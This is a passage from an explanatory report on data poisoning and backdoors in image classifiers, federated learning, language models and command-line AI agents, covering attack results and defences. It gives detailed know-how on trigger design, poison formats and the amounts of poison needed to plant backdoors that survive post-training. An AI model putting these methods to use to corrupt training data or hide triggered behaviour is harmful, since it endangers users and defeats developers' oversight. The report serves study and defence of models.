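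Ideally, the gradients would match at every stage of training, but this is infeasible. Geiping and colleagues instead matched only the gradients' direction, using one fixed set of parameters from a clean model that was already trained. When they trained new networks from scratch, the poisoned examples still pushed the parameters in the attacker's intended direction throughout training. In networks trained on clean data, the ordinary examples pushed the parameters the opposite way, towards the correct answer.

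The first tests of gradient matching used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. With 1% of the training images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials on an 18-layer network. In the same setting, feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of trials and MetaPoison in 42.5%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time by altering 0.05% of the images by no more than 8 brightness levels per pixel.

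These attacks depend on how well the attacker guesses the developer's methods. Developers routinely crop, shift and mirror images during training, and in one CIFAR-10 test this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to about 91% when the attackers simulated the same alterations while designing the poison. On a benchmark that allowed only smaller pixel changes, poison designed on one type of network worked 45% of the time on that type but only 8% of the time on a quite different type. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's automated training service, whose inner workings they couldn't see. The wrong label was the model's top answer in one of five runs and among its top five answers in all five.

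### Planting a backdoor

In attacks on a single target, the attacker must choose the input in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration with neural networks in *BadNets*. In their scenario, the attacker is an outside firm that a customer pays to train a model. The firm could therefore also adjust the training settings, but the backdoor came from poisoned data.

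Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data of a model that reads handwritten digits. They copied training images, lit up a pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every clean image, and changed the copies' labels. In tests with every possible pair of original digit and false label, the model gave the false label to at least 99.9% of the images of the original digit that contained the pixel or pattern. Its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell, so a customer who tested it only on clean images would have had no reason to reject it.

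They then trained a detector for American road signs. Poisoned versions mistook stop signs with a sticker-sized mark for speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time. One version made the same mistake with a real stop sign near their office that had a yellow sticky note on it. Inside a related road-sign model, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the mark was present. Some of the poisoning's effect survived when they retrained the later layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model was right on 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of those with the mark.

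A small calculation shows why a backdoor can do so little damage to clean accuracy. Take the values 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9 again, but this time let the model give each input a score

*s* = *wx* + *c* + *vt*

where *x* is the ordinary value and *t* is a trigger feature that is 0 in all clean data and 1 when the trigger is present. A negative score means class A and a positive one class B. Training aims for −1 on A and +1 on B and uses the squared error, so the gradient for the trigger's weight *v* is

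2(*s* − target) × *t*

For every clean example, *t* is 0, so this gradient is also 0. Clean examples therefore never change *v*, however many there are. They determine only *w* and *c*, and the best fit is *s* = 0.31(*x* − 5), which puts the boundary at 5.

The attacker now adds an example with *x* = 8 and the trigger present, labelled A. Without the trigger, the score at 8 is 0.93. Setting *v* to −1.93 brings the score on the poisoned example to exactly −1, its target. Its error is then zero, so *w* and *c* keep the values they got from the clean data, and every clean input gets the same score as before. With the trigger, inputs of 7, 8 and 9 score −1.31, −1 and −0.69, so the model assigns all three to class A.

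If the attacker added several poisoned examples with different values of *x*, no single weight could fit them all perfectly, and the remaining errors would slightly shift *w* and *c*. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) show that if the poisoned example lies entirely in a direction that clean data never use, a linear model trained with it gives the same outputs on clean data as one trained without it. Pixels that are always dark in clean data, like those in the corner of the digit images, provide such a direction. They also prove that one poisoned example can be enough to create a backdoor when clean data do use the direction, if the example is strong enough to outweigh them. They do not examine whether a filter would detect such an extreme example.

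The influence formula leads to the same conclusion. When *t* is always 0, the loss has no curvature in the direction of *v*, so a change in that direction does not raise the loss on clean data. Real data often vary a little in every direction, so attackers look for the directions where the data vary least. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows mathematically that these are the most effective directions for a trigger in the linear models it analyses. It also finds that the attack's success peaks at some finite trigger strength and then declines. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can also exploit spare capacity, by planting a backdoor in a linear classifier that has more dimensions than its clean data use.

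Neural networks build their own features during training rather than starting with a separate weight for each possible trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) find that this makes an attack easier. They compared a linear model with a model that squares the value of a single learned feature. Training on poisoned data makes that feature detect the trigger, and squaring makes its response grow faster than the trigger's strength. With 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the linear model needs a trigger 10 times stronger, while the model with the learned feature needs one only about 3.2 times stronger. These results come from formulas that assume idealised data and a feature already aligned with the trigger. In experiments on three sets of real images, networks that learned their own features also responded to weaker triggers than networks whose features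 were frozen.

### Poisoning what a language model does and believes

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that the trigger in a language model can be a particular word, a sentence or a style of writing. With any of these triggers, training works as usual, by making the token that comes next in the training text more likely.

The most direct way to poison a model is to train it on examples of the target behaviour. If a document contains a trigger followed by the response the attacker wants, training makes the model more likely to give that response after that trigger. Boisvert and colleagues used this method against agents, with poisoned traces that each recorded a model carrying out the malicious action.

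Attackers can also write poison that states a rule as fact, such as that a certain assistant always recommends a certain brand. Training on this text makes the model more likely to produce that sentence, but it changes the assistant's recommendations only if the model also applies the description to its own behaviour, which it may not do. The text is useful to attackers because it reads like ordinary prose and needs neither an odd phrase nor an example of bad behaviour. In tests by Graf and colleagues, plain claims also survived rewriting far better than triggers did.

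A model learns false beliefs in much the same way, but without a trigger. Text that repeats a false claim makes the model more likely to produce the claim whenever the subject comes up. Accurate text on the same subject makes it less likely to do so, just as clean numbers in an average reduce the effect of corrupted ones. By this reasoning, a falsehood about an obscure company should be easier to plant than one about the capital of France, because little in the training data would contradict it.

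In all these cases, a close reader could see what the poisoned text was about. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes came to favour cats too, even though there was no mention of cats in the numbers.

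Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student generally had to share a base model for a trait to pass between them. A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, suggests why. Its number output is *a* + *b*, its liking for cats is *a*, and both parameters start at 0. A teacher with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 has a value of 2 for both the number output and the liking for cats. A student that starts from 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number output receives equal gradients on *a* and *b*, so both end at 1. Its number output then matches the teacher's, and its liking for cats has risen to 1, half the teacher's. If the student had a different base model, its liking for cats might depend on a third parameter, which the same training would leave at 0.

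This condition limits the attack, because a poisoner would need a teacher built on the same base model as the victim's to pass on a trait this way. Such a teacher is easy to get for an open-weight model and much harder for a private one. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of further training that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The paper's evidence comes from open-weight models. The effect also appeared reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't check the explanation there.

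### Corrupted updates in shared training

In federated learning, a malicious participant can send an invented update without poisoning any data, because the server never sees the training records. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that tamper with the model itself "model poisoning" and list them under both availability and integrity violations.

Suppose a server is estimating an average and sends out its current guess, *m* = 5. Four honest participants hold the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10, and return the gradients 2, −2, −6 and −10, which add up to −16. The server averages all the gradients it receives and subtracts a quarter of that average from *m*. A fifth participant, the attacker, wants *m* to jump to 10 in one round. That takes an average gradient of −20, or a total of −100 from five participants, so the attacker sends −84.

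A participant with real data would need a record of 47 to produce that gradient. If the software on each device rejected any number above 12, the most extreme honest gradient would be −14, and poisoned data could not have had this effect, but an invented update doesn't have to correspond to any possible record. The attacker still had to know the total of the other updates to hit 10 exactly. Peinemann and colleagues cite a general version of this result by Blanchard and colleagues, who showed that someone who controls one term in a sum and knows all the others can give the sum any value.

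A participant can plant a backdoor in the same way. The attacker trains a private copy of the shared model on poisoned data and sends the difference between the copy's weights and the original's as the update. If the server averages ten updates, each counts for only a tenth, so the attacker multiplies the difference by ten to cancel the dilution. This makes the update unusually large, and a server that limits the size of updates would shrink it. The attacker can instead send smaller corrupted updates over many rounds, but the honest participants' updates may then gradually undo the change.

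## How much corrupted data does it take, and do larger models resist it better?

The first experiments on poisoning the pretraining of large language models gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data and measured what that percentage could achieve. This approach assumes that an attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows, much as they would to shift an average. For example, raising an average from 7 to 10 by adding copies of the number 22 takes one copy for every four honest entries. A list of a thousand honest entries therefore needs 250 copies, and the copies make up 20% of the final list whatever its length.

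### A fixed share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) inserted invented conversations at random positions in the pre-training data, where they made up 0.1% of the total. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then post-trained every model on clean data to make it a chatbot.

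The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the chatbot produce gibberish, repeat the confidential text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the chatbot's comparisons, for example towards one brand of printer or the false belief that California is larger than Texas.

All but one of the attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models behaved like clean ones. The exception was the attack on harmful requests, where the trigger often made answers incoherent but not measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their briefly trained models weren't capable enough to learn such a complex behaviour.

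They then reduced the share of poisoned data in the gibberish attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% of the training data as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%.

A 0.1% share of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach that share through Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the data they drew on. If well-timed edits can corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, the attacker controls just under 0.3% of that data. But Wikipedia is a much smaller part of newer collections such as Dolma 3. If attackers needed to corrupt a fixed share, the growth of training datasets would protect large models, because attackers would have to supply more poisoned data.

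The experiment couldn't show whether they do, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A fixed share of corrupted data was therefore also a fixed amount.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, following the common rule of 20 tokens of data per parameter. The smallest model therefore got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each of these eight datasets and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

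The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, the inverse of the probability a model gives to a typical token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to a probability of 1 in 50. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the threshold for this attack lies between those two numbers. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data under the 20-token rule and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required 0.0035% of the data at every size, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

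The earlier results fit this pattern when converted from shares of the training data to token counts. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens, but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with 420,000 and failed with 168,000. The match is only rough, because the documents had different formats and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training.

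Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second behaviour, a switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever share of the data was poisoned. It also made little difference whether they introduced the poison a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost at the end.

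The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the behaviour when many of them were packed into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn it.

Clean text without the trigger does little to counteract a backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution the clean text does cause.

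### The count in fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open 8-billion-parameter chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

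For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers fitted the equation

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this equation, raising *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the β needed for any given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so this one is no basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

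The number of corrupted examples needed depends on training settings. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't know the exact number needed, and so has reason to add extra.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. During continued pretraining, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. It faded much faster when they trained the models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, because a developer unaware of a backdoor would not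 know which behaviour to train against.

A larger limitation of the main experiment is that it trained models to produce gibberish. This behavior is easy to learn and measure, but an attacker can do little with it beyond making a model useless in certain contexts. Souly and colleagues also did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training.

### Backdoors that make an agent act

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tests a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine. The agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages, which were training on example answers, training on preferences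 between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The study compares two kinds of trigger. One is a string of unusual characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other is ordinary text, in this case any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker doing anything further. The most effective poison consisted of documents that stated the link between trigger and action as a fact and otherwise read like technical writing.

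To score each model, the researchers gave it about 1,000 prompts with the trigger and ran each prompt 32 times. The table shows the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
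| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single occasion. For the rare string, the successes were also concentrated on a minority of prompts. Only 10.5% of prompts produced at least one success, but about 44% would have if every try had had the same 1.8% chance.

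Success rose with model size on both measures and for both triggers. All three sizes had the same training data and the same amount of poison, so neither the amount of poison nor its share of the data can explain the rise. The researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. Results varied widely between runs, however. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model had success rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

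Post-training did not weaken the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, which taught the model the conversation format that agents use. The rate stayed near that level through the other two stages. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones and almost never took the harmful action without a trigger.

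The researchers also tested lower poisoning rates, using the rare string and one 4-billion-parameter run at each rate. Success in 32 tries fell from 20.0% at 0.1% poisoning to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The slight rise at the end is probably noise. The 20.0% figure comes from the most successful of the three original runs, so the drop looks steeper than it would from an average run.

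The lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with slightly less poison, 420,000 tokens, but in this study the lowest rate caused the harmful action on only 1.4% of prompts. Their figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and other backdoors may need more. This study did not test lower rates with the much more effective ordinary-text trigger.

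### A bias that faded in larger models

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments would get into training data, also trained models on such comments and found the opposite trend. The comments favoured one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies such as Boeing and Airbus, and contained no trigger. The researchers pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then instruction-tuned them (trained them on example conversations). They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

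With 0.1% poison in a format that labelled the two speakers, the score rose by these amounts compared with a clean model of the same size:

| Parameters | After pretraining (percentage points) | After instruction tuning (percentage points) | Share of the effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
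| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining shifted models of every size by about the same amount, but the larger ones lost more of the shift during instruction tuning. Each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons, so the small differences between the two largest models may be noise, but the fall from 7.4 points to between 1 and 3 is less likely to be.

Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the training data fixed, so their larger models were trained on more poisoned data. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 times as much as the smallest one, which makes its lower retention more surprising.

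Their lower poisoning rates also allow a rough test of whether the number of poisoned tokens matters for a bias. At 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points in pretraining. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model saw about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The token counts and shifts were similar, even though the smaller model's poisoning rate was ten times higher. Other pairs of models match less well, so the number of poisoned tokens explains only part of the effect.

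### Why the two trends differ

The different measures can't account for the disagreement, because success in the agent study rose with model size even when the researchers counted single tries. The amount of post-training is also an unlikely cause, because the agents had more of it than Graf and colleagues' models and still kept their backdoors.

The format of the poison matters a great deal. In the agent study, replacing documents that stated the rule with transcripts that demonstrated the harmful action reduced success with the ordinary-text trigger from 92.7% to 3.2% at 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which are closer to transcripts. But the transcripts worked slightly better in the largest agent than in the smaller ones, so format alone doesn't explain why the bias faded in larger models.

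The attacker's aim is a more likely explanation. Clean post-training data is unlikely to contain a trigger, but training on it changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies. Larger models may learn the new way of answering more thoroughly.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison, testing triggered attacks and untriggered biases with the same amount of poison, range of models and post-training. Only the attack that made models repeat their prompts clearly became more effective with size. The biases persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment that planted backdoors after pretraining, found them more persistent in larger models. The evidence suggests that larger models retain some kinds of poison better than others, but it does not support a general rule that they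 resist poison.

Medical falsehoods are another form of poison without a trigger. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, a team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital system, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The most popular open tests of medical models did not detect the poisoning. A 2025 summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, concludes that such models could compromise patient safety.

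The result shows that an attack on facts can succeed with a tiny share of the data, but not whether success depends on that share or on the number of poisoned documents. There is more reason to expect clean data to dilute this attack than a backdoor, because accurate medical text competes with the falsehoods.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

In the studies discussed so far, clean data either weakened the poison or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the attack did not work without clean data.

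The researchers began with a version of Cloud and colleagues' subliminal learning experiment. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing a particular first name. A student with 8 billion parameters, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher wrote without the German instruction, in response to prompts with other names or no name. A new student trained on the combined lists gave German answers to 72.0% of test prompts containing that first name and to none of the others.

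The extra training time didn't cause the effect. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the task of continuing a list always appears with the name, so training can link German to either one. The task makes up much more of each example, and linking German to it takes a smaller change to the model. The test prompts contain the name without the task, so the trait doesn't appear. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so only the name can account for the trait.

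They express this in a simple regression model. If *L* is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger, then

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity between the clean task and the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. For illustration, the researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (*q* = 1) raises *L* to 76%. Adding unrelated clean examples (*q* = 0) has no effect.

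The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100 of them, *c*/*n*ₚ is 15, and no amount of clean data can raise *L* above about 6%. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the student needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the trait.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In one test, Clarke and colleagues marked images of the digits 0 to 4 with a small patch and labelled them 7. A network trained on 500 of these, along with correctly labelled images of other digits, mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it fell to 6.2%. The clean images strengthened the effect only when they contrasted with the poisoned ones by showing the same digits without the patch.

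A developer could therefore train a test model on a supplier's dataset, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with similar clean data. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on poison they had designed themselves, and they did not test pretraining. The German backdoor failed to form when they used a simpler training algorithm, and one of the models learned it without clean data when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

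### Loss of general quality

An attacker who wants to make a model worse overall faces something closer to the averaging problem, because bad text competes with good text everywhere. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much pretraining on corrupted data raised a model's perplexity on clean text. They found that the relative increase Δ roughly followed a power of the poisoning rate ε:

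Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

The exponent *a* was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length, although the standard theory predicts *a* = 2.

The averaging model shows why the error grows with the square of the poisoned share. For the list 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average squared error is lowest at *m* = 7. If a share ε of the data consists of 22s, the average moves to 7 + 15ε, and the error on the clean numbers rises by (15ε)², or 225ε². With 1% poison the increase is 0.0225, and with 2% it is 0.09, four times as much. A small move away from the minimum barely raises the error because the loss curve is flat there.

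Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any model whose loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum at the clean solution. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of that distance. A fractional exponent means one of those conditions on the loss has failed.

They propose that two things together break the rule. One is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The other is a cut-off that limits the influence of extreme examples and changes with the amount of poison. A high cut-off τ preserves more of the useful information, so the error from discarding it shrinks as τ^(−β). But it also lets each poisoned example do more harm, which adds an error of ετ^γ. The numbers β and γ describe how quickly the two errors change. They balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)),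 and squaring the resulting error gives

*a* = 2β/(β + γ)

If β and γ are both 1, *a* is 1, so doubling the poison doubles the damage instead of quadrupling it. As the tails get lighter, β grows and *a* approaches 2 again.

The amount of data per parameter also matters in their simplified model. With plentiful data, a little poison affects every parameter, but clean examples largely outweigh it. With scarce data, poison affects only a few parameters, but those have too few clean examples to correct the error. For one choice of tail, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data, where cutting the poison to a hundredth reduces the damage only to a tenth.

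Language models have no explicit cut-off of this kind. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time has a similar effect, because the model has not yet learned from the directions in which the loss has the least curvature.

Their measurements don't settle whether larger models are more robust. At a comparable point in training, both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A higher *C* means more damage, while a higher *a* means the damage falls faster as the poisoning rate drops, so which of two models is more robust depends on the poisoning rate.

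### What is untested in the largest models

The largest model pretrained on poisoned data in these studies had 13 billion parameters. A model with 520 billion parameters would be 40 times as large and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need 10.4 trillion tokens. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough to make it produce gibberish, they would make up about one token in 25 million. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that 250 might be enough, but they cover only a roughly twentyfold range of model sizes.

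Many companies now also train large models with an extra stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality data, and *Agentic Backdoors* notes that nobody knows whether this stage changes how poison persists. The largest agent in that study had only 4 billion parameters and had learned to produce one fixed command. It is an open question whether a similar amount of poison could teach a coding agent to write a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits, and whether more complex behaviours of this kind take more poisoned examples to teach.

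Outside researchers can't easily answer these questions, because a single training run at that scale costs too much. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers insert harmless backdoors into their own large training runs at several poisoning rates, then check which backdoors remain in the finished model. None of these studies reports such a test on a frontier model.

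## How can poisoning be prevented, detected or removed?

Developers cannot read trillions of tokens to find 250 poisoned documents, or find a backdoor by reading billions of weights. Defences therefore look for indirect signs of tampering or limit the damage it can do. Each requires something the defender must already have, such as a trustworthy copy of the data, a clean model or the trigger itself. Some of the defences with the best experimental results require things a real defender would rarely have.

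### Securing the data and the systems that hold it

The simplest defences establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. A provenance record lists a dataset's source, version, collection method, processing steps and labellers. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends such records for models as well. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use these records to identify which models used its data, return to an earlier version of the dataset and retrain. But records can only block poisoned data if someone builds a check that uses them, and a dishonest supplier can fill them with false claims.

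A hash exposes a changed file only if the attacker can't replace the hash too. To prevent this, the publisher can sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check this digital signature, but an attacker who alters the file can't produce a valid new one. For a model, the signature has to cover the weights and the configuration files, code and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) that come with them. OWASP notes that a change to any of these can alter the model's behaviour. Developers can also take a fingerprint of the weights they have approved and check that it still matches before release. This would expose an edit to even a few neurons made after the approval, but not one made before it.

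Restricted access protects the data from intruders and from most insiders. Under the principle of least privilege, people and programs get only the access their work requires, so an engineer who needs to read training examples can't necessarily change them. OWASP also suggests separating the machines that train the model from those used to collect and prepare data. The developer can then check the data as it enters the training machines, and an intruder on an ordinary development machine can't add anything after the check. A corrupt employee whose job is to edit the data can still poison it, though logs and a second reviewer make the tampering harder to hide.

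All these controls work only if the data was good when the developer first recorded it. Suppose an attacker posts a poisoned comment in March and a crawler collects the page in April. The provenance record gives the correct address and date, the hash matches, the signature is valid and nobody has tampered with the file, but the page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it. The hashes that now accompany LAION-400M have the same limit. They can reveal an image that someone swapped after the curators made the list, but not one that was malicious from the start.

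### Screening the data

A developer has to examine the content to find poison that was in the data from the start. Outlier detection removes examples that don't fit the rest. One such method, TRIM, trains a model, discards the examples with the largest errors and repeats. Suppose the data is 4, 6, 8, 10 and a poisoned value of 22. The average is 10, and 22 is the furthest from it. Discarding 22 brings the average back to 7.

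TRIM works when the poison conflicts with the clean data, but a backdoor may not conflict with it. In the linear model with a separate trigger feature, the poisoned example ended up with an error of zero, so TRIM would keep it. Reject on Negative Impact, which measures how much each example harms the model's performance on test data, can also miss backdoors because they barely affect performance on clean tests. Some defences instead look for unusually low error. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes an earlier one that isolates examples the model learns unusually quickly.

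Other methods examine the internal features of a model trained on the suspect data. If an attacker has labelled marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, the network's features for the "speed limit" class may fall into two groups, one for real speed-limit signs and one for the marked stop signs. This approach requires the full training set and poisoned examples that resemble one another. OWASP warns that skilled attackers can design poisoned data to resemble clean data, and that a strict filter discards rare but valid data. OWASP gives no success rates and recommends testing each method on data with known poison.

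Filtering and rewriting are also incomplete defenses. Dolma 3's filters rejected most of the pages with simulated comments, but an attacker can make up for that by posting more. Rewriting removed most triggers but left most of the promotional claims. Three of the four language models that screened poisoned agent traces from the web missed nearly all of them. Deduplication stops an attacker who posts one text 250 times, but not one who writes 250 different texts.

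Poisoned documents are hard to filter out of a very large corpus, even with a very accurate detector. Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 99% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, far too many to investigate. The developer could discard them all, losing 0.1% of the corpus, and the two or three poisoned documents left would probably be too few to matter. But an attacker who expected this could plant 25,000 documents, so that about 250 got through. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

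### Limiting the influence of each participant

A developer can also design training so that a few bad contributions have little effect, without identifying them. In federated learning, researchers call this robust aggregation. In the earlier example, four honest participants returned gradients of 2, −2, −6 and −10, and an attacker sent −84 to push the shared estimate from 5 to 10 in one round. If the server takes the median (the middle value) of the five gradients instead of the average, it gets −6, and the estimate moves only to 6.5. Without the attacker, the average would have moved it to 6. The median stays between −6 and −2 whatever the attacker sends, so the estimate ends up between 5.5 and 6.5.

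The server doesn't need to know who is dishonest, but it does have to assume that most participants are honest and that their updates are similar. Three attackers out of five could set the median to any value they liked. A hospital with unusual patients may also send an honest update that is far from the others, and the median largely ignores it. Finally, an attacker can send updates within the normal range and pull the model slightly in the same direction in every round. (Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because it caps the influence of every record, including poisoned ones.)

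### A guarantee from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds for any kind of poisoned example. The developer uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of several separate slices, trains one model on each slice and takes a vote among the models on every input. The hash must depend only on that example, because otherwise one new example could move others to different slices.

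Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. An inserted example enters only one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. After 119 switches the vote is 501 to 499 and the result stands, while after 120 it is tied at 500 and depends on the tie-breaking rule. The general formula is

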